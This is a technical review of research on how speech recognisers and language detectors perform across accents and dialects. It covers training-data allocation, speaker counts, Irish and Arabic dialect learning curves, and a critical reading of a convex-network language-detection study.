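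The estimates of the exponent p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, so the 0.5 in the worked example is near the top of the range. With a lower p, extra clips would close the gap much more slowly.

A developer can fit the formula to a small pilot sample and use it to choose the allocation for the full collection. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 book reviews, half from each genre, choosing the allocation with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. On average, this gave the worse-off genre a lower error than either equal shares or population shares did, without raising the overall error. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot can therefore suggest which group needs more data, but the exact percentage it recommends is unreliable. Some accents in Common Voice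 have fewer recordings in total than this pilot had reviews.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues also found the fits unstable on other image and text data, and fitted straight lines instead. In their experiments, models did no better on some groups when trained on more data from those groups.

Two features of the formula limit its use for small samples. First, it only applies above a minimum group size, which Rolf and colleagues set between 50 and 2,500 examples depending on the dataset. Very small groups can produce meaningless predictions, such as an error above 200% in the worked example if B had a single clip. Second, the formula treats all data from other groups as interchangeable and never harmful. But in the skin-lesion data, leaving out the largest contributing study raised the classifier's score on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.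 This score measures how well it ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, where 1 is perfect.

There is some evidence that recognisers follow similar curves. *OWLS* (2025) reports that the word error rate (WER) of multilingual recognisers falls as a power of model size and of computation, though this result does not concern accents. For training data, *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) gives a learning curve for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. WER was 12.5% with 50 hours of training speech, 9.8% with 200 hours and 7.7% with 1,000. Each doubling removed roughly 7% to 13% of the remaining errors, which corresponds to an exponent between 0.1 and 0.2 if δ is zero. The curve was less regular at the very start, where one hour of training reduced the character error rate (CER) from 25.4% to 17.0% but raised WER from 44.4% to 47.6%.

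### More speakers or more hours

The formula uses the number of clips, regardless of who recorded them. Yong and colleagues tested whether the number of speakers matters by varying it while holding the hours fixed. In each language, all the training speakers had the same accent: American for English, Mexican for Spanish and Anhui province for Mandarin. The test accents were all absent from this training data: six second-language accents for English, four regional accents from Spain for Spanish and seven from China for Mandarin. They trained three models for each setting, with a different random choice of speakers wherever there were enough to choose from.

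With five hours of English, going from 1 speaker to 15 cut CER on the unseen accents by about a fifth, from 19.8% to 15.6%. Adding speakers also reduced CER in Spanish, from 8.7% to 7.4%, and in Mandarin, from 23.1% to 21.3%. In the next table's comparison, every speaker contributed the same number of minutes. Its figures differ slightly from those above, presumably because they come from different training runs.

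| Language and total speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

In English, the curve had almost levelled off by ten speakers. In Mandarin it was still falling steeply at fifteen, but there was less Mandarin speech, and the hours of speech seem to have mattered about as much as the number of speakers. With five hours or more, Mandarin CER was only 21% to 23%. The Mandarin result for five speakers had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, so it depended a lot on which five people were in the training set.

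CER on unseen accents also fell in all three languages when Yong and colleagues kept the number of speakers fixed and increased the minutes from each, though sometimes by less than it would have with new speakers. In Mandarin, ten speakers with ten minutes each gave a lower CER than five speakers with thirty minutes each, even though the ten had recorded only two-thirds as much speech in total.

Yong and colleagues also trained English models on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American speaker. As the hours increased, CER kept falling for other American speakers but stayed near 20% for the second-language accents. For these accents, training on 40 hours from one speaker gave worse results than training on 5 hours from 15 speakers.

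A likely explanation is that a recogniser trained on one voice can't separate the features of the words from those of the speaker. With fifteen voices, it can learn to ignore more of the variation between people, some of which resembles the differences between accents. Clips from a single speaker are partly redundant as training data, much as they are when used to test accuracy. A version of the scaling formula for speech would need to count speakers separately from clips.

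The English test set had only six speakers, one for each accent. Because every model was tested on the same six people, this is enough to show a four-point drop in the average, but six speakers are far too few to show which accents benefited. The training speakers were volunteers reading audiobooks, so the results may not apply to conversation.

An earlier experiment that did not compare accents also found that more speakers helped. In *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) used ten hours of labelled audiobook speech and raised the number of speakers from 24 to 251. For one version of wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, WER on the harder test recordings fell from 25.6% to 22.8%. The proportional gain was smaller than Yong and colleagues found for English, but their English curve levelled off before 24 speakers. The effect was larger in self-training,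 where a model transcribes unlabelled speech and then learns from its own transcripts, perhaps because a model that starts with few speakers makes more mistakes in those transcripts. WER in self-training fell from 20.9% with 24 speakers to 16.0% with 120, but was no lower with 251.

A more extreme case comes from Manx and Cornish, the Celtic languages of the Isle of Man and Cornwall. Bartley and Ragni (2025), in *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*, trained Manx recognisers from scratch on 16 or 102 minutes of speech. With more than ten speakers, the longer training set cut WER on careful speech from 53% to 35%, but with one speaker WER rose from 76% to 79%. The recordings from many speakers also covered the same kinds of material as the tests, while the single speaker was reading literature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaker count. For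 Cornish, they fine-tuned Whisper on 39 hours from one reader. WER was 7.7% on similar read speech and 72.6% on a five-minute interview. Some of that difference must come from the conversational style, and a five-minute test with one speaker is too small to give a precise figure.

### More accents with the same number of speakers

Yong and colleagues found little sign that a wider mix of accents among the training speakers helps a recogniser cope with new accents. They started with 20 American speakers for English, and with 15 speakers of a single accent for Spanish and for Mandarin. They then replaced up to four speakers, one at a time, with people who each had a different accent. CER on the unseen accents fell slightly at first in English and Spanish and then rose again. In Mandarin it didn't improve at all. They concluded that anyone collecting speech for a new language should prioritise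 the number of speakers over the number of accents.

The design tested only a small amount of accent diversity, though. Even with the maximum of five accents, 16 of the 20 English speakers were American, and 11 of the 15 speakers in the other two languages had the original accent. Yong and colleagues chose this imbalance because real collections usually have one dominant accent. Each added accent had just one speaker, so the model could not separate the Irish accent, for example, from the Irish speaker's individual voice. The experiments on speaker count suggest that models generalize poorly from a single speaker.

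The choice of accents probably also mattered. The speakers added in English all had first-language accents (Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand), while the test speakers all had second-language accents. Canadian English is very close to American English, and there is no strong reason to expect that training on a New Zealander's vowels would help a recogniser with a Vietnamese speaker's consonants. A fairer test would compare twenty speakers of one accent with four speakers from each of five accents, including some second-language accents.

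The result also applies only to accents that nobody in the training set has, so recording Irish speakers may still help Irish speakers. Whether it does is the more important question for a developer who knows which accents the users will have, and the evidence on it is more encouraging.

### Learning curves for particular accents and dialects

The first few clips in an accent can make a large difference. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an English recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 on between 1 and 500 recordings of Indian or Korean English. Before fine-tuning, its average WER on three Indian speakers was 25.6%. WER fell to 19.5% with three real recordings (about eleven seconds of speech) and to 11.4% with 500 (about half an hour). Over 40% of the improvement therefore came from the first three clips.

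Results varied with which recordings the researchers happened to draw. With three recordings, the standard deviation between runs was 3.1 points for Indian English and 2.7 for Korean English. A developer who tries this once could easily get a result several points better or worse than the average.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to accent. The training and test recordings came from the same collection, so the recogniser may have adapted partly to the collection's microphones and reading style. A test on American speakers recorded in the same way would have helped separate these effects. The gains varied between speakers. Among the three Korean speakers, the one with the highest initial WER improved from 28.1% to 14.1% and the one with the lowest improved from 20.5% to 11.6%, which narrowed the gap between them from 7.6 points to 2.5.

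Arabic shows the same early gains, but mostly for its standard variety. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) fine-tuned Whisper-Small on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that broadcasters and officials use. The first fifth of the data, roughly six hours, cut WER by almost ten points, and the remaining 26 hours or so cut it by about six more. *N-Shot Benchmarking of Whisper on Diverse Arabic Speech Recognition* (2023) reports that a larger Whisper model reached a WER of 15.5% on similar recordings after four hours of training data, compared with 13.3% after almost 32 hours. Adding hours didn't reliably help on broadcast speech in a mixture of dialects. The paper's explanation is that a random sample of the training speech may not contain the dialects in the test.

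For the spoken dialects, Özyilmaz and colleagues compared types of training set instead of sizes. They used up to 20 hours each of Gulf, Levantine, Iraqi, Egyptian and Maghrebi Arabic, and trained one model per dialect and one on all five. The pooled model had far more speech to learn from, yet its WER on each dialect was on average about 8% worse than that of the dialect's own model. Under the scaling formula, adding speech from other groups can never raise the error rate. The pooled model still has the practical advantage that it can serve speakers of all five dialects, while a model for one dialect often did badly on the others. Error rates averaged over 80% across the tests, perhaps partly because dialect spellings vary, so a reasonable transcript can still count as wrong.

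The most informative experiment on dividing training data among dialects used Irish, which has three main dialects and no spoken standard. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter pretrained model on equal amounts of speech from Ulster, Connacht and Munster, and then added 30 hours from one dialect at a time. Every training set also included about five hours of non-native speech.

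| Training speech | WER, Ulster | WER, Connacht | WER, Munster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours per dialect | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| 30 more hours of Ulster | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 30 more hours of Connacht | 34.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% |
| 30 more hours of Munster | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| 46 hours per dialect | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

Even with equal hours of recordings per dialect, the error rate was higher for Ulster speakers than for Munster speakers, by 6.7 points at 16 hours and 6.3 points at 46. If the whole gap had come from the own-data term with an exponent of 0.5, it should have shrunk to about 4 points. Either the exponent is much smaller than that, or Ulster speech has a higher δ under this model, in which case more recordings alone would never close the gap. Two dataset sizes are too few to tell which, particularly because the first 16 hours were read speech and the other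 30 were mostly conversation and broadcasts.

Speech from one dialect also didn't help speakers of the other two equally, a difference that the total number of clips doesn't capture. Lonergan and colleagues removed each dialect from the training set in turn and compared the result with a balanced set of the same total length. Removing Ulster speech raised WER for Ulster speakers from 39.7% to 52.7%, and removing Munster speech raised it for Munster speakers from 34.1% to 46.2%. For Connacht speakers, removing their own dialect raised WER only from 34.2% to 39.1%, and removing Munster speech raised it almost as much, to 38.1%. Removing Connacht speech barely changed WER for Munster speakers. Connacht lies between the other two regions, and its speakers seem to benefit from their neighbours' recordings in a way that the neighbours don't benefit from theirs.

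Even so, adding 30 hours of Ulster speech gave the lowest overall WER of the three additions, 28.5%, and the smallest gap between the best and worst dialects, 5.2 points. Adding 30 hours of speech from Munster, which already had the lowest error rate, gave an overall WER of 29.1% and widened the gap to 10.9 points.

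## Language detectors trained on 20 to 2,000 clips per accent

A language detector trained on 20 clips per accent identified the right language about 98% of the time across ten accents of English and Chinese. Feng and colleagues reported this result at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. An ordinary neural network trained on the same clips did worse than guessing. The researchers credit the difference to their training method, which makes finding the network's weights a convex problem. But the ordinary network may have stopped training too soon, and in a related test a much older kind of classifier did nearly as well as the new one.

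### How a wrong label produces the wrong language

At each step, Whisper's decoder assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In Whisper's training data, the Malay marker came before Malay text, so a decoder that starts from this marker gives Malay words high probabilities even where English words fit the sounds better. The probabilities also depend on the text already written, so each Malay word makes another more likely. The same feedback can make the decoder repeat a word many times. In the transcript of the Singaporean hotel guest, six of the thirteen words are "seorang", Indonesian for "a person".

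MMS instead uses the label to select an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for one language (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026, *CLD* project page). If the label is wrong, MMS processes English speech with another language's parameters.

Whisper normally detects the language itself. Before producing any text, the decoder scores about a hundred language markers and picks the one with the highest score. Using 1,000 clips for each of these groups, Feng and colleagues measured how often Whisper-Small chose correctly without further training.

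| Speech | Correct language |
|---|---|
| Midwestern American English | 100% |
| United States English | 98.5% |
| Scottish English | 96.8% |
| Southern African English | 83.1% |
| Singaporean English | 75.2% |
| Filipino English | 74.5% |
| Malaysian English | 61.4% |
| Taiwanese Mandarin | 98.7% |
| Pu-Xian | 11.1% |
| Min Dong | 10.3% |

Hindi varied too, from 57.8% for speakers whose first language was Kashmiri to 92.7% for Marathi speakers.

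The 100% for Midwestern English may come from very few people, because "Midwestern" is one of the labels that Common Voice volunteers write for themselves. The results also list "low" and "demure" as English accents, with 99.9% each. Malaysian English still trails United States English by 37 points, so the gap doesn't depend on the Midwestern label. Some rows probably repeat the same clips, since "Zimbabwe" and "Southern African" each have 831 correct clips, and "Pakistan" and "India and South Asia" each have 967.

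### Accents mistaken for languages

When a detector misidentifies the language of accented speech, it often labels it as the speaker's first language or a related one. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, tested a 21-million-parameter detector trained on 6,628 hours of YouTube speech. Its average accuracy on German was 93.4% for mainstream accents and 61.3% for second-language accents. When it misidentified Dutch-accented English, it labeled it as Dutch 82.6% of the time.

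To test which cues the detector used, Bafna and Wiesner cut long clips into short pieces and reversed the order of the pieces. Reversing half-second pieces reduced its accuracy on English accents from outside the United States by only 1.9%. This destroys most phrases and many words but leaves individual sounds intact, so the detector must have relied mainly on short sound patterns. Second-language speakers tend to carry these patterns over from their first language. A different model, the most accurate on accented speech, lost 15.8% in the same test, which suggests that it made more use of words.

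The heads in Feng and colleagues' study average the encoder's lists over a clip. This discards the order of the lists, although each one still reflects the sound around it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, found the same confusion in detectors built on MMS. The version covering the most languages labelled only 14% of Indian-accented English clips as English. On two other collections of second-language English, it managed 57% and 93%. They then found the direction in the encoder's output that best separates native English from native speech in the speakers' first languages. Accented English lay between the two groups along this direction, so they removed it from every clip:

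x′ = x − (û · x)û

Here x is the clip's list of numbers, û is a unit vector in that direction, and û · x is the clip's position along it. Across five versions of the detector, applying this formula raised the share of Indian-accented clips labelled as English by 51 to 71 percentage points and hardly changed the labels for native speech. The encoder's output therefore contained enough information to identify the language, but the classifier was using it incorrectly.

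### Ten accents, four training sizes and four detectors

In their main small-sample test, Feng and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish English from Chinese. The English clips are from Indian, Malaysian, Singaporean, Pakistani and American speakers, and the Chinese clips are of Mainland, Taiwanese, Hong Kong, Min Dong and Pu-Xian speech. Most recordings come from Common Voice, and the Singaporean ones from a national speech collection. They also altered the speed, pitch and volume of recordings and added background noise.

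They built training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 clips per language, which is 20, 100, 200 and 2,000 per accent. The number that reached the training algorithm may have been smaller. The released *CLD* code sets aside a tenth of each dataset for validation and a tenth for testing, which would leave 16 of every 20 clips. They compared four detectors:

- Whisper-Small's default detector, with no further training
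- Whisper-Small after fine-tuning on the clips and their transcripts
- an ordinary neural head on the frozen encoder
- a convex head on the same encoder, trained with their new method

Whisper's default detector can label a Malaysian English clip as Malay, but a two-language head can only answer English or Chinese. A fairer baseline would compare only Whisper's English and Chinese scores, which requires no training clips. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of a trained head's advantage comes from training and how much from having fewer possible wrong answers.

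### How the convex head learns

Both heads have the same basic form. A hidden unit multiplies the clip's features x by a list of weights u, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The head multiplies each unit's output by a second weight a, then adds the units together:

score = Σ a_j × max(0, u_j · x)

Ordinary training adjusts u and a together in small steps to reduce the error on the training clips. Because the two sets of weights multiply each other, the error can have many valleys, and training may stop in one that isn't the lowest. In a convex problem, every valley is equally low, so a method that keeps going downhill reaches the best possible value. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 how to rewrite this kind of network's training as a convex problem.

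1. List the possible on/off patterns. Each unit is on for some training clips and off for the others. If each clip were a single number and the clips were −1, 2 and 3, a positive weight would turn a unit on for the second and third clips, and a negative weight would turn it on only for the first.
2. Fix one pattern for each unit. Let X contain the features of all the clips, one clip per row, and let D be a matrix that keeps the rows where the unit is on and sets the others to zero. The unit's output is then D × X × u, with no bend at zero.
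3. Merge the two layers. Only the product of u and a affects the score, so one list of weights can replace both. Units that raise the score get a list v, and units that lower it get a list w.
4. Require the weights to match the pattern. Xv must be zero or positive for every clip where the unit is on and zero or negative where it is off. The same condition applies to w.
5. Minimise the error plus a penalty on large weights:

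loss(Σ D_i X(v_i − w_i), labels) + β Σ (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

The predictions are now a weighted sum of the unknowns, and the loss is a convex function of the predictions, so the whole problem is convex. β sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖v‖ is the length of the list v. The penalty matches the usual one on squared weights because doubling u and halving a leaves the output unchanged, and the smallest squared-weight penalty over all ways of dividing the weight between them equals the length of the merged list.

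The rewritten problem is equivalent to the original only if it includes every pattern. With 200 clips and 768 features per clip, almost any combination of on and off is possible, which gives about 2²⁰⁰ patterns. The researchers therefore use a small random sample of the patterns. They solve the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits it into easier pieces, solves these in turn and brings the answers into agreement.

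The guarantee of a global optimum applies only to the sampled problem, and only if the solver runs to convergence. The paper's settings stop it after six rounds. The best fit to the training clips also may not be the most accurate detector for new speakers. A developer still has to choose β, the number of patterns and the number of rounds, although Feng and colleagues describe their method as free of such settings, called hyperparameters. One solver setting is 0.0001 in the paper and 0.1 in the released English–Chinese heads.

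On a larger five-language dataset, the convex head trained in 64 seconds, compared with 840 for the ordinary head and 1,097 for fine-tuning Whisper. The paper also reports that the convex head needed 13 times less computation than the ordinary one, but the reported computation is the training time multiplied by the same constant for all three methods, so it isn't separate evidence.

### What the stability guarantee covers

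Feng and colleagues prove that a small change in the encoder's output can't change the head's label if the margin was large enough before the change. The margin is the score of the correct language minus the highest score of any other language, so it is positive when the label is right.

Suppose the clip's features change by an amount δ. Replacing negative values with zero never makes a difference larger, so the output of one unit changes by at most |a| × ‖u‖ × ‖δ‖. Let B be at least the sum of |a| × ‖u‖ over all the units. No language's score can then move by more than B × ‖δ‖. In the worst case, the correct language's score falls by that amount and a rival's rises by the same amount, so

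new margin ≥ old margin − 2 × B × ‖δ‖

and a correct label can't change as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the margin divided by 2B. For example, with a margin of 3 and B = 5, the label is safe against any change smaller than 0.3. After training the convex head, a developer can calculate B by adding up the lengths of the lists v and w.

The safe distance doesn't measure how far an accent moves a clip's features. If a Malaysian speaker's "hello" is a distance of 2 from an American speaker's, a safe distance of 0.3 doesn't cover the difference. A clip that the head already mislabels has a negative margin, so it gets no protection. The calculation also needs a limit on how much the encoder's output can change when the sound itself changes, and Feng and colleagues say that such limits can be highly pessimistic for deep encoders. None of their tables gives the safe distance for an actual clip.

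The inequality also holds for an ordinary head, whose weights give a value of B in much the same way, so it can't explain why the convex head was more accurate.

### Accuracy by accent and sample size

Each set of four numbers below gives accuracy in percent after training on 20, 100, 200 and 2,000 clips per accent.

| Accent or variety | Test clips | Default Whisper | Fine-tuned Whisper | Ordinary head | Convex head |
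|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | 190 | 93 | 93 / 93 / 92 / 95 | 0 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 / 97 / 95 |
| Malaysian English | 215 | 63 | 64 / 58 / 53 / 63 | 2 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 / 90 |
| Singaporean English | 205 | 81 | 81 / 79 / 75 / 81 | 0 / 98 / 100 / 97 | 99 / 100 / 99 / 95 |
| Pakistani English | 189 | 96 | 96 / 96 / 95 / 98 | 5 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 98 / 99 / 99 / 97 |
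| American English | 204 | 96 | 96 / 95 / 96 / 97 | 2 / 98 / 100 / 97 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 95 |
| Min Dong | 71 | 10 | 10 / 21 / 42 / 70 | 90 / 25 / 21 / 100 | 100 / 89 / 97 / 100 |
| Pu-Xian | 216 | 15 | 15 / 26 / 38 / 92 | 89 / 20 / 26 / 99 | 99 / 96 / 100 / 100 |
| Hong Kong | 184 | 66 | 66 / 72 / 78 / 92 | 93 / 0 / 31 / 94 | 95 / 95 / 99 / 100 |
| Taiwanese | 181 | 97 | 97 / 99 / 100 / 100 | 96 / 9 / 22 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |
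| Mainland Chinese | 205 | 91 | 91 / 93 / 94 / 95 | 95 / 9 / 27 / 100 | 97 / 99 / 100 / 100 |
| All clips | 1,860 | 74 | 74 / 76 / 78 / 89 | 44 / 58 / 66 / 99 | 98 / 98 / 99 / 97 |

The bottom row pools all the clips because the paper's totals are inconsistent. Some are pooled, others are averages over accents, and a few match neither. One count for fine-tuned Whisper also doesn't match the percentage beside it, and the table uses the percentage.

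The convex head is far more accurate than the ordinary head at the three smaller training sizes. With 2,000 clips per accent, the ordinary head overtakes it, 98.5% to 96.9%. All 57 of the convex head's errors at that size are English clips labelled as Chinese, and 21 of them are Malaysian. Extra data shouldn't normally make a detector worse, so the drop may well come from the settings. The paper's English–Chinese setting used a network size of only 10, which may be too small for that much data. The *CLD* documentation for the released English–Chinese heads lists a size of 64 and an accuracy of 99% on 1,860 test clips.

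Fine-tuning Whisper helped most where the default detector was worst. Accuracy rose from 10% to 70% on Min Dong and from 15% to 92% on Pu-Xian, and both improved most between 200 and 2,000 clips. The released code's example command makes three passes through the data in batches of eight. If the paper used the same settings, 200 clips would give 60 to 75 small updates to a model with 240 million parameters, which would help explain why the smallest dataset made almost no difference.

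Whisper was right on 63% of Malaysian English clips both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 2,000 clips. This is odd, since no training clip was in Malay and the model could have avoided errors by never choosing the Malay marker. The paper doesn't discuss this result. Overall accuracy rose by 15 points, but the gap between the English accents with the highest and lowest accuracy grew slightly, from 33 points to 35.

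The accents had equal shares of the training data by design, so unequal allocation can't explain why Malaysian English did so much worse than American English under fine-tuned Whisper. Min Dong may be an exception at the largest size. The released datasets reserve a tenth of their clips for testing, and the largest has 1,860 test clips, the same number as the paper reports. If this is the same test set, Min Dong has only 71 test clips and therefore about 700 clips in total, instead of 2,000. That could be one reason fine-tuned Whisper remained worse on Min Dong than on Pu-Xian.

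Whisper's default results should be the same at every training size, because the detector has had no further training. They are identical at three of the sizes but change at 200 clips per accent, where Min Dong's accuracy is 27.27% instead of 9.86%. No whole number of correct clips out of 71 gives 27.27%, but 3 out of 11 does, so this figure probably comes from a smaller test. Hong Kong speech also scored 90.5% in the earlier test of 1,000 clips but only 66% here. That gap is too large for chance if the clips are independent, so the recordings or their processing probably differed.

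### Collapse onto one language

When trained on few clips, the ordinary head collapsed, meaning that it gave nearly every clip the same label. Trained on 20 clips per accent, it labelled 93% of the Chinese clips correctly but only 2% of the English ones. Its overall accuracy was 44%, and a detector that labelled every clip Chinese would have scored slightly better, at 46%. Trained on 100 clips per accent, it labelled 99% of the English clips and 89% of the Chinese clips as English.

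Feng and colleagues attribute the second result to the dominance of English in Whisper's pretraining. That could have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the head was biased towards Chinese when it had fewer clips. In their five-language test, the ordinary head on Whisper-Small was biased towards Indonesian, giving that label to 34% of Chinese clips and 23% of Malay ones. The convex head was accurate with the same encoder, so the encoder's output still contained the differences between the languages.

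Too little training is a more likely cause. The released code's example command trains the ordinary head for 10 passes in batches of 256 clips, so a set of 200 clips gives one update per pass. The paper's search went up to 20 passes, so at that batch size the head would have had at most 20 updates, whereas with 2,000 clips per accent it could have had more than a thousand. A head that has hardly changed from its random starting weights gives similar scores to all speech, so it almost always picks whichever language started with a slightly higher score. The example command is for the five-language data, so the settings for the small sets may have been different.

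Training the ordinary head on 200 clips for a thousand updates would be an easy test of this. The paper instead reports a search over learning rates, weight penalties and numbers of passes, which lowered accuracy on the smallest sample by 2.7 points. The search selected settings by their accuracy on validation clips, which number only 20 if a tenth of 200 clips is held out.

Collapse can also make an accent gap look small. At 100 clips per accent, the ordinary head's accuracy on the five English accents ranged only from 97.5% to 100%, but it also labelled most Chinese speech as English. A detector that labelled every clip as English would have no gap between English accents. A check for accent gaps therefore also needs to measure how often the detector gives the same label to speech in other languages.

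### Older classifiers in the five-language test

Feng and colleagues ran a second test on 16,000 clips of English, Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Hindi in 24 accents, or roughly 670 clips per accent before they set some aside for validation and testing. They also included simpler classifiers. A linear support vector machine separates classes with flat boundaries, placed as far as possible from the nearest clips, and training one is itself a convex problem. A kernel support vector machine allows curved boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a clip the label of the most similar training clips.

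| Language detector | Accuracy, Whisper-Small | Accuracy, Whisper-Large-v3 | Accuracy, MMS-1B | WER, Whisper-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 71.5% | 80.3% | 67.0% | 139.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.2% | 71.5% | 49.8% | 145.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 93.9% | 95.0% | 56.5% | 48.7% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 94.3% | 95.8% | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary head | 77.4% | 96.1% | 86.1% | 53.8% |
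| Convex head | 97.2% | 98.1% | 97.0% | 31.7% |

On Whisper-Small, the convex head improved on the default detector by 26 points and the linear support vector machine by 22, so most of the gain there needed only a small trained classifier on top of the encoder. The case for the new method is stronger on MMS-1B, where the convex head reached 97% and both support vector machines did worse than the default. The paper doesn't explain why they did worse on that model.

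The English–Chinese test, which had the smallest training sets, did not include a support vector machine. This would have been the natural comparison, because with 768 features and a couple of hundred clips, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the training clips perfectly. Without it, the results can't show that a developer with 20 clips per accent needs the convex method.

In this test, the default detector in Large-v3, a larger model from 2023, was about nine points more accurate than the one in Whisper-Small, which dates from 2022. The ordinary head also worked well on Large-v3's encoder, where it was only two points less accurate than the convex head.

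Word error rate (WER) improved with the convex head mainly because the decoder stopped writing in the wrong language, as Feng and colleagues say. The decoder stays frozen, so the remaining 31.7% WER on Whisper-Small includes errors it makes even with the correct language label. Because it is frozen, changes in the label should also account for changes in the transcripts, but they don't seem to in the English–Chinese test. When the training set grew from 20 to 2,000 clips per accent, the convex head's wrong labels rose from 31 to 57, yet WER fell from 36.0% to 21.6%. Different test clips or different processing of the transcripts could explain this.

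According to the project page, reruns with new random seeds gave slightly stronger results throughout. The released five-language heads have about the same detection accuracy as in the paper, but their WERs are higher. The WER for Whisper-Small is 48.2%, about the same as the linear support vector machine's in the paper. The released *CLD* head for MMS-1B, tested on 1,546 clips, has an accuracy of 96% and a WER of 48.1%, compared with 97% and 45.3% in the paper.

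### Min Dong and Pu-Xian as separate languages

The largest gaps in the English–Chinese test involve speech that many linguists would not call an accent of Chinese. Mozilla Common Voice suggests treating speech as one language if its speakers can mostly understand one another. It lists Min Dong (as Eastern Min) and Pu-Xian (as Heng Hua) separately. The international standard for language codes also gives Min Dong its own code within the grouping "Chinese", as Global Recordings Network's *Chinese, Min Dong language* shows.

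Without Min Dong and Pu-Xian, the default detector's accuracy on Chinese rises from 61% to 85%, the same as on English. These two varieties therefore account for almost all of its apparent weakness on Chinese accents. This objection doesn't apply to the gap between Malaysian and American English.

The correct label also helps Min Dong speakers less than one would expect from the accuracy figures. With the Chinese marker, the decoder produces the kind of Chinese it learned in pretraining, which was probably mostly Mandarin, so it can't reliably transcribe Min Dong words it never learned. A correct label helps a Malaysian speaker of English much more, because the decoder already has nearly all the words it needs.

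### New speakers and the hotel trial

The high accuracy of the trained heads may not carry over to new speakers. Feng and colleagues describe how they divided their clips but don't say that they kept each speaker's clips together. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 1.0* has 1,045 Min Dong clips from 31 speakers, and *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 2.0* has 2,007 Pu-Xian clips from 29. If the study's clips came from similarly few people, a random split would put most speakers in both the training and test sets. A head could then identify the right language by recognising a voice or microphone from training. Odyssey 2026's *TidyLang Challenge* addresses this problem by using recordings of people who each speak several languages, so that a voice alone doesn't reveal the language.

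The released head trained on the smallest set reportedly reached 100% accuracy, but on only 20 test clips. Even if the clips were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

In the hotel exercise, five people in Singapore spoke directly to the system in English, and ten in southeastern China did so in Mandarin. All three detectors ran on Whisper-Small.

| Detector | English prompts | Wrong language | Mandarin prompts | Wrong language |
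|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 595 | 59 (9.9%) | 300 | 148 (49.3%) |
| Ordinary head | 450 | 22 (4.9%) | 450 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Convex head | 450 | 12 (2.7%) | 450 | 2 (0.4%) |

The default detector chose the wrong language for almost half of the Mandarin prompts. The abstract of an earlier workshop version of the study, *Convex Neural Networks For Robust ASR Language Detection*, puts misidentification at up to 49.33% and cites an article on Singaporean English. That figure probably comes from this result. Ten people from one region are too few to support a general rate, and Feng and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration.

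Both trained heads did much better than the default, and the ordinary head showed no sign of collapse. In English, the ordinary head produced 22 wrong labels and the convex head produced 12. That difference could be due to chance even if the prompts were independent, which they are not, because they came from only five people. In Mandarin, the transcripts had 14 word errors with either head. In English, they had 81 with the ordinary head and 26 with the convex one, a larger difference than would be expected from ten extra wrong labels unless those ten prompts were long.

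## Bias already present in the pretrained encoder

A pretrained encoder can represent some accents less clearly than others before a developer trains anything on a small sample. If the encoder produces almost the same numbers for a Vietnamese speaker's "rice" and "rise", a head trained on a few hundred clips has little information for telling the two words apart, even if the developer divides those clips evenly among accents.

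Many speech encoders are self-supervised, meaning they learn from recordings without transcripts. During pretraining, wav2vec 2.0 learns to identify hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them. What the encoder learns depends on the voices in the recordings, even though there are no transcripts to favour one pronunciation over another.

### Errors at each layer of the encoder

An encoder is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the layer below. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) measured how well each layer supports recognition for different groups of speakers. They froze the encoder and trained five probes on each layer. A probe is a single linear layer that learns to turn the encoder layer's output into text. They tested the encoder of Whisper-medium and seven self-supervised encoders, including one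 trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, one on speech in 53 languages and one only on French.

The test speech came from two collections of voice commands, Sonos and Fair-Speech. Sonos has 166 hours from 1,038 people, with labels for age, gender, dialect and whether the person is a native speaker. Fair-Speech doesn't identify its speakers, so the researchers used software to group similar voices and keep the training and test speakers apart. A few people may still appear in both sets.

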